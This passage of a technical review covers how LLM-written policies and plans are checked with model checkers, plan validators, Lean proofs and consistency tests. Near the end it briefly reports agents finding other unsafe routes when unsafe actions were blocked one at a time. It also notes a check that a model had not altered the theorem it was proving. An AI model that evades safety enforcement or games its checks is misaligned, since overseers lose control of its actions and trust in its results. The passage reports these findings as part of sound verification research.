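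| Task type | Initial instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cool an object and put it away | 13.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Find and place two objects | 27.7 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
| Read an item | 29.1 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| Put on an item | 24.8 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| Zap an item | 10.4 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

The trained reflector did better on all six types, and on five of the six when it read three episodes at a time. The gains over the initial instructions are probably somewhat too high, because each run produced ten sets of instructions and the table shows the best set's score on the same tasks used to choose it. This is the selection problem that Hu and Tang measured. Both reflectors were scored this way, so the comparison between them is fairer.

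Shalev and colleagues also tested the reflectors trained on MiniHack in ALFWorld. The reflector that read five episodes at a time beat the untrained model on four of six task types, and raised success at heating an object and putting it away from 21.9% to 40.6%. The one that read three did worse than the untrained model on all six. The researchers suspect that small batches made training harder, because a batch of only failed attempts gives the reflector no reward to learn from.

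## Checking rules with planners, simulators and formal verifiers

A program can check explicit conditions more reliably than a language model can by criticising its own work. For example, a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a policy is to meet a requirement in a mathematical model of an environment. This probability has no sampling noise, unlike an average over rollouts, and the calculation can trace a failure to one situation and one rule.

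### A rule list and its worst case

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, language models write rule lists for a robot on a grid. The robot must visit three goals in order while an obstacle patrols a fixed path. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, stay out of later goals until their turn with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7.

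The researchers wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand. A move is `closer` if it brings the robot nearer to the next goal, and `risky` if the robot could slip onto the patrol path or into a later goal. Conditions can use only the numbers 0 and 1, which discourages rules that fit only one map. A rule can allow several moves, and the robot follows the first rule that allows any move.

A model checker called PRISM then calculates the worst case for each requirement:

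w(R) = min_σ P(ψ | σ)

Here R is the rule list, ψ is the required outcome, and σ ranges over every way of choosing among the moves that R allows, whereas a rollout would test only one. The list passes on that map if w(R) reaches the threshold for every requirement.

One draft by Claude Haiku 5.5 had a worst-case probability of 0.187 of avoiding the obstacle before the first goal, far below the required 0.7. The feedback described a situation that contributed heavily to this failure, in which the robot was in the top row and the obstacle was about to enter the cell to the robot's right. Rule 3 allowed any `closer` move that did not hit a wall or the obstacle or enter a goal too early. Only the move down met these conditions, and the robot had a 15% chance of slipping right, into the obstacle, when it made that move.

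In the next version of the policy, Haiku added `!risky`, meaning "not risky", to rule 3. This corrected more than the one bad move, because the condition applies every time the rule does, on any map.

The feedback gave each move's immediate risk of collision (15% for up, 70% for right, 15% for down and none for left) but not the best move. Haiku could therefore see that left was safe for the next step, but it still had to work out a general condition from one example.

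### How often the rule lists passed

For each set of training maps, the system ran six or eight separate attempts of up to seven rounds each. A program then tried small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or adding a condition. The table gives the percentage of unseen maps on which the final lists passed. Most of these maps were larger than any training map.

| Method | Random maps | Maps with a set pattern |
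| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3 | 89.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.9 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 60.2 |
| Haiku, restarts instead of feedback | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Haiku, feedback but no automatic edits | 85.7 | 71.8 |
| Haiku, first draft only | 76.2 | 43.1 |

The restarts used about as many model calls as the full method but no feedback. Feedback added about 14 percentage points on both kinds of map, although the difference was statistically significant only on the random ones. On the patterned maps, restarts alone produced most of the full method's improvement over the first draft. The automatic edits, which required no diagnosis by the language model, also helped Haiku.

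None of the method's rule lists passed in long games of Pac-Man (50 or 100 moves), where the policy had to keep the probability of capture at or below 56%. The requirement was very strict, though, because at 50 moves even the best possible policy beats the limit by only 0.9 percentage points.

The figures in the table are percentages of maps, not of runs. The requirement allows the robot to hit the obstacle in up to 30% of runs on each of the three legs, so collisions can still happen on a map where a list passes. If a list fails on a map, the system looks for another stored list, then tries to write a new one, and postpones the run if that fails too.

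### Counterexamples compared with scores

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) compares exact feedback with a cruder report in the same repair loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote functions that estimate how far a puzzle is from being solved. If the function is good, a simple program can solve the puzzle by always making a move that lowers the estimate. A checker searches for a position where no move lowers the estimate, and returns that position with all the estimates.

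In one puzzle, block 1 sat on block 2 and block 3 sat on block 4, and the task was to swap the two upper blocks. The first function estimated 4 for this position but 5 after either upper block was lifted, because it counted the blocked destination only once a block was in the air. The program therefore got stuck. Gemini's final version accounted from the start for the blocks being in each other's way, so its estimate was 6 at first and 5 after a lift.

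With counterexamples in the feedback, the final functions solved 623 of 900 test tasks. When the feedback gave only a training task that the function had failed and the amount of searching done, they solved 412. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of counterexamples, because the prompt without them asked for functions that suit a more thorough search, which can back out of dead ends. With that search, the functions written without counterexamples solved 573.

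Pereira and colleagues needed an average of 3.4 functions per run, compared with 25 for an earlier method that samples functions and keeps the best. Evaluation took about 11 minutes per kind of puzzle instead of 206 hours of processor time, partly because the checker stops at the first counterexample.

A checker can also catch a revision that improves a score but violates another requirement. In Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a language model writes the weights of a small neural network that chooses actions. In one run, the language model revised the weights to match a set of optimal actions more closely, which raised accuracy to 98.4% but made the policy violate a safety requirement about its fuel reserve. The model checker detected the violation, and one more revision removed it.

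### Correcting the strategy before the program

If a program faithfully follows a bad strategy, debugging the code may not reach the real fault. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, therefore had models correct the strategy first. Their goal was a generalized plan, a program that solves every task of one kind, such as delivering any number of packages between any cities. They described the tasks in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each action requires and what it changes. The method has four steps:

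1. The model writes a strategy in pseudocode, which has the structure of a program but uses ordinary words.
2. The model follows the strategy to write plans for six small tasks, and a program called VAL checks the plans.
3. If a plan fails, the model receives the error, works out which part of the strategy caused it, and revises that part. It can do this up to five times.
4. The model turns the best strategy into Python and debugs the program on the same six tasks.

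In the delivery tasks, trucks carry packages to an airport and planes fly them to other cities. One strategy left out unloading the truck, so VAL rejected the step that loaded the package onto the plane. The model traced the error to the package still being in the truck and added the missing unloading step.

Stein and colleagues tested the method on 17 domains (kinds of task). The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with up to three initial programs and up to six revisions of each. They did not run the ablations with DeepSeek.

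| Model | Best baseline | Full method | No strategy correction | No reflection on code errors | One initial program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 60 | 49 | 48 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 | 42 | 48 | 50 | 42 | 45 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 44 | 64 | 59 | 54 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68 | 82 | – | – | – |

Correcting the strategy raised GPT-4o's score by 11 points and Qwen's by 5, but Llama did slightly better without it. GPT-4o gained even more from writing several programs. With only three runs per domain, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

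Pseudocode can't run, so VAL checks the strategy only indirectly, through a plan the model writes by following it. If the model makes a mistake while following a sound strategy, VAL correctly rejects the plan, but the model then revises the strategy instead of fixing the mistake. The model may also add a step that the strategy lacks, in which case the gap isn't found until someone runs the program.

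A program that passes six small tasks may still fail on others. For two of the models, the researchers read the programs that had solved every test task and found that they would solve any task the benchmarks' generators could produce. A follow-up, *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), automates this check. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote each program together with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The model started from the earlier strategies, which the researchers had checked and revised where necessary. Lean accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains, and each took between 9 and 54 minutes to produce.

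The system also checked that the model had not altered the theorem or relied on extra axioms. The proofs cover only tasks that meet conditions supplied by the user. In one domain, a worker tightens nuts with spanners that each work only once, so a condition requires at least as many spanners as nuts. The program for a transport domain solved every test task, so its missing proof is not evidence that the program is bad.

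### Withholding actions when predictions disagree

During a cyberattack, nobody has an exact model of the network and the attacker. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use disagreement as a warning sign instead. At each step, the model proposes three actions, such as isolating a server or blocking an address, and predicts how long recovery will take after each. The system calculates the consistency of these predictions:

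λ = exp(−(β/N) Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Tᵢ is the predicted time remaining after action i, T̄ is the average prediction, N is the number of actions, and β is set to 0.9. If all the predictions are equal, λ is 1. If λ is 0.9 or less, the system withholds all three actions and seeks feedback. Otherwise it chooses the action with the shortest predicted time.

This test is very strict. Hammar and colleagues give predictions of 10, 11 and 12 as an example of similar estimates, but these give λ = exp(−0.9 × 2/3) ≈ 0.55, which is too low to pass their own threshold. Predictions of 10, 10 and 11 also fail, with λ ≈ 0.82, so if the model predicts in whole numbers, all three must match.

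The test also has a problem when one action is excellent and the other two are poor. Accurate predictions will then differ, so the system will withhold the good action. The predictions may also agree perfectly when all three actions rest on the same false belief, since the model can be consistent but wrong, as in self-critique without outside evidence.

To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 sets of proposals in which the action the system would have chosen was hallucinated. They use the word broadly, for any action that doesn't shorten the expected time to recovery. Their bound is:

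P(the system accepts | its chosen action is hallucinated) ≤ κ

With their threshold, κ is 0.05. The proof assumes that the calibration sets are independent and that new cases come from the same distribution. A new type of attack could break the second assumption, and so could the feedback, because it changes the prompt from which the model writes its next proposals.

Even with this bound, more than 5% of accepted actions can be hallucinated. Suppose the system accepts 5% of hallucinated actions and 50% of sound ones. Hallucinated actions then make up about 2% of what it accepts if 20% of the actions it considers are hallucinated, but about 47% if 90% are.

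After withholding an action, the system can test it in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) or ask an expert. In the experiments, however, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action would or wouldn't work, so the results provide little evidence of how useful a simulator would be.

On 25 recorded incidents, the system needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. Withholding inconsistent actions cut the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of the requests were unnecessary. Its 14-billion-parameter model was also trained specifically for incident response, so the comparison with larger models doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency test.

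### Requirements, blind spots and costs

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking of rule lists | An exact probabilistic model, formal requirements and a vocabulary for the rules | Anything absent from the model or the requirements | About 13 minutes to write a list, then 2.7 seconds to check it on a new map |
| Strategy correction with VAL | A formal description of the actions, and example tasks | Faults that the example tasks don't trigger | 17 to 91 model calls per domain |
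| Consistency test | Calibration cases and a source of feedback | Errors on which the predictions agree | Three proposals and predictions per attempt, plus any feedback |

Ordinary rollouts need only an environment that can run the policy, but it takes many of them to measure a probability precisely. In an example from the rule-list paper, a list narrowly fails because its worst-case probability is 0.793, just below the required 0.8. Distinguishing the two values with the usual error rates would take about 26,000 rollouts. Checking a plan with VAL differs little from running it, because actions in VAL's tasks have fixed effects, so a single run shows whether the plan works.

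Model checking, unlike rollouts, requires a model of the environment's possible states, so it becomes difficult when there are too many of them. PRISM could not build the full model of the 100-move Pac-Man game, but it could check the 14.1 million states that remained after a rule list restricted the moves.

Writing a rule list also takes longer than having PRISM calculate a policy for one map, but reusing the list makes up for the extra time after about nine 10 × 10 maps or three 14 × 14 maps from the patterned families.

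### What a guarantee covers

Suppose a model checker tests the forager's policy against one requirement, that the forager never runs out of energy away from the hut. The checker would find the faulty energy rule, but it would not flag the ban on red berries, and it would pass a forager that never left the hut. If the person who wrote the formal model also believed that red berries were poisonous, the checker could report that the ban was necessary.

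The same applies to numbers in the model. PRISM's results for the grid depend on a 15% chance of slipping to each side. If the real robot slipped twice as often, the move down beside the obstacle would be twice as dangerous, and the calculated worst cases would no longer hold. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies an agent's plans before the agent uses any software tools, similarly depends on accurate formal descriptions of those tools.

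Language models can help write formal descriptions, but they often get the meaning wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into PDDL were correct in meaning. A checker given a faulty translation can correctly prove something other than what was intended.

Enforcing a correct requirement one action at a time may not be enough either. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The reviewers rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low because each depends on only one or two studies.

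Trials on the real system can reveal errors in the model of that system. When HuGo's button-pressing program ran on the real robot, the hand stopped short of the button, which a proof about the simulated robot would not have revealed.
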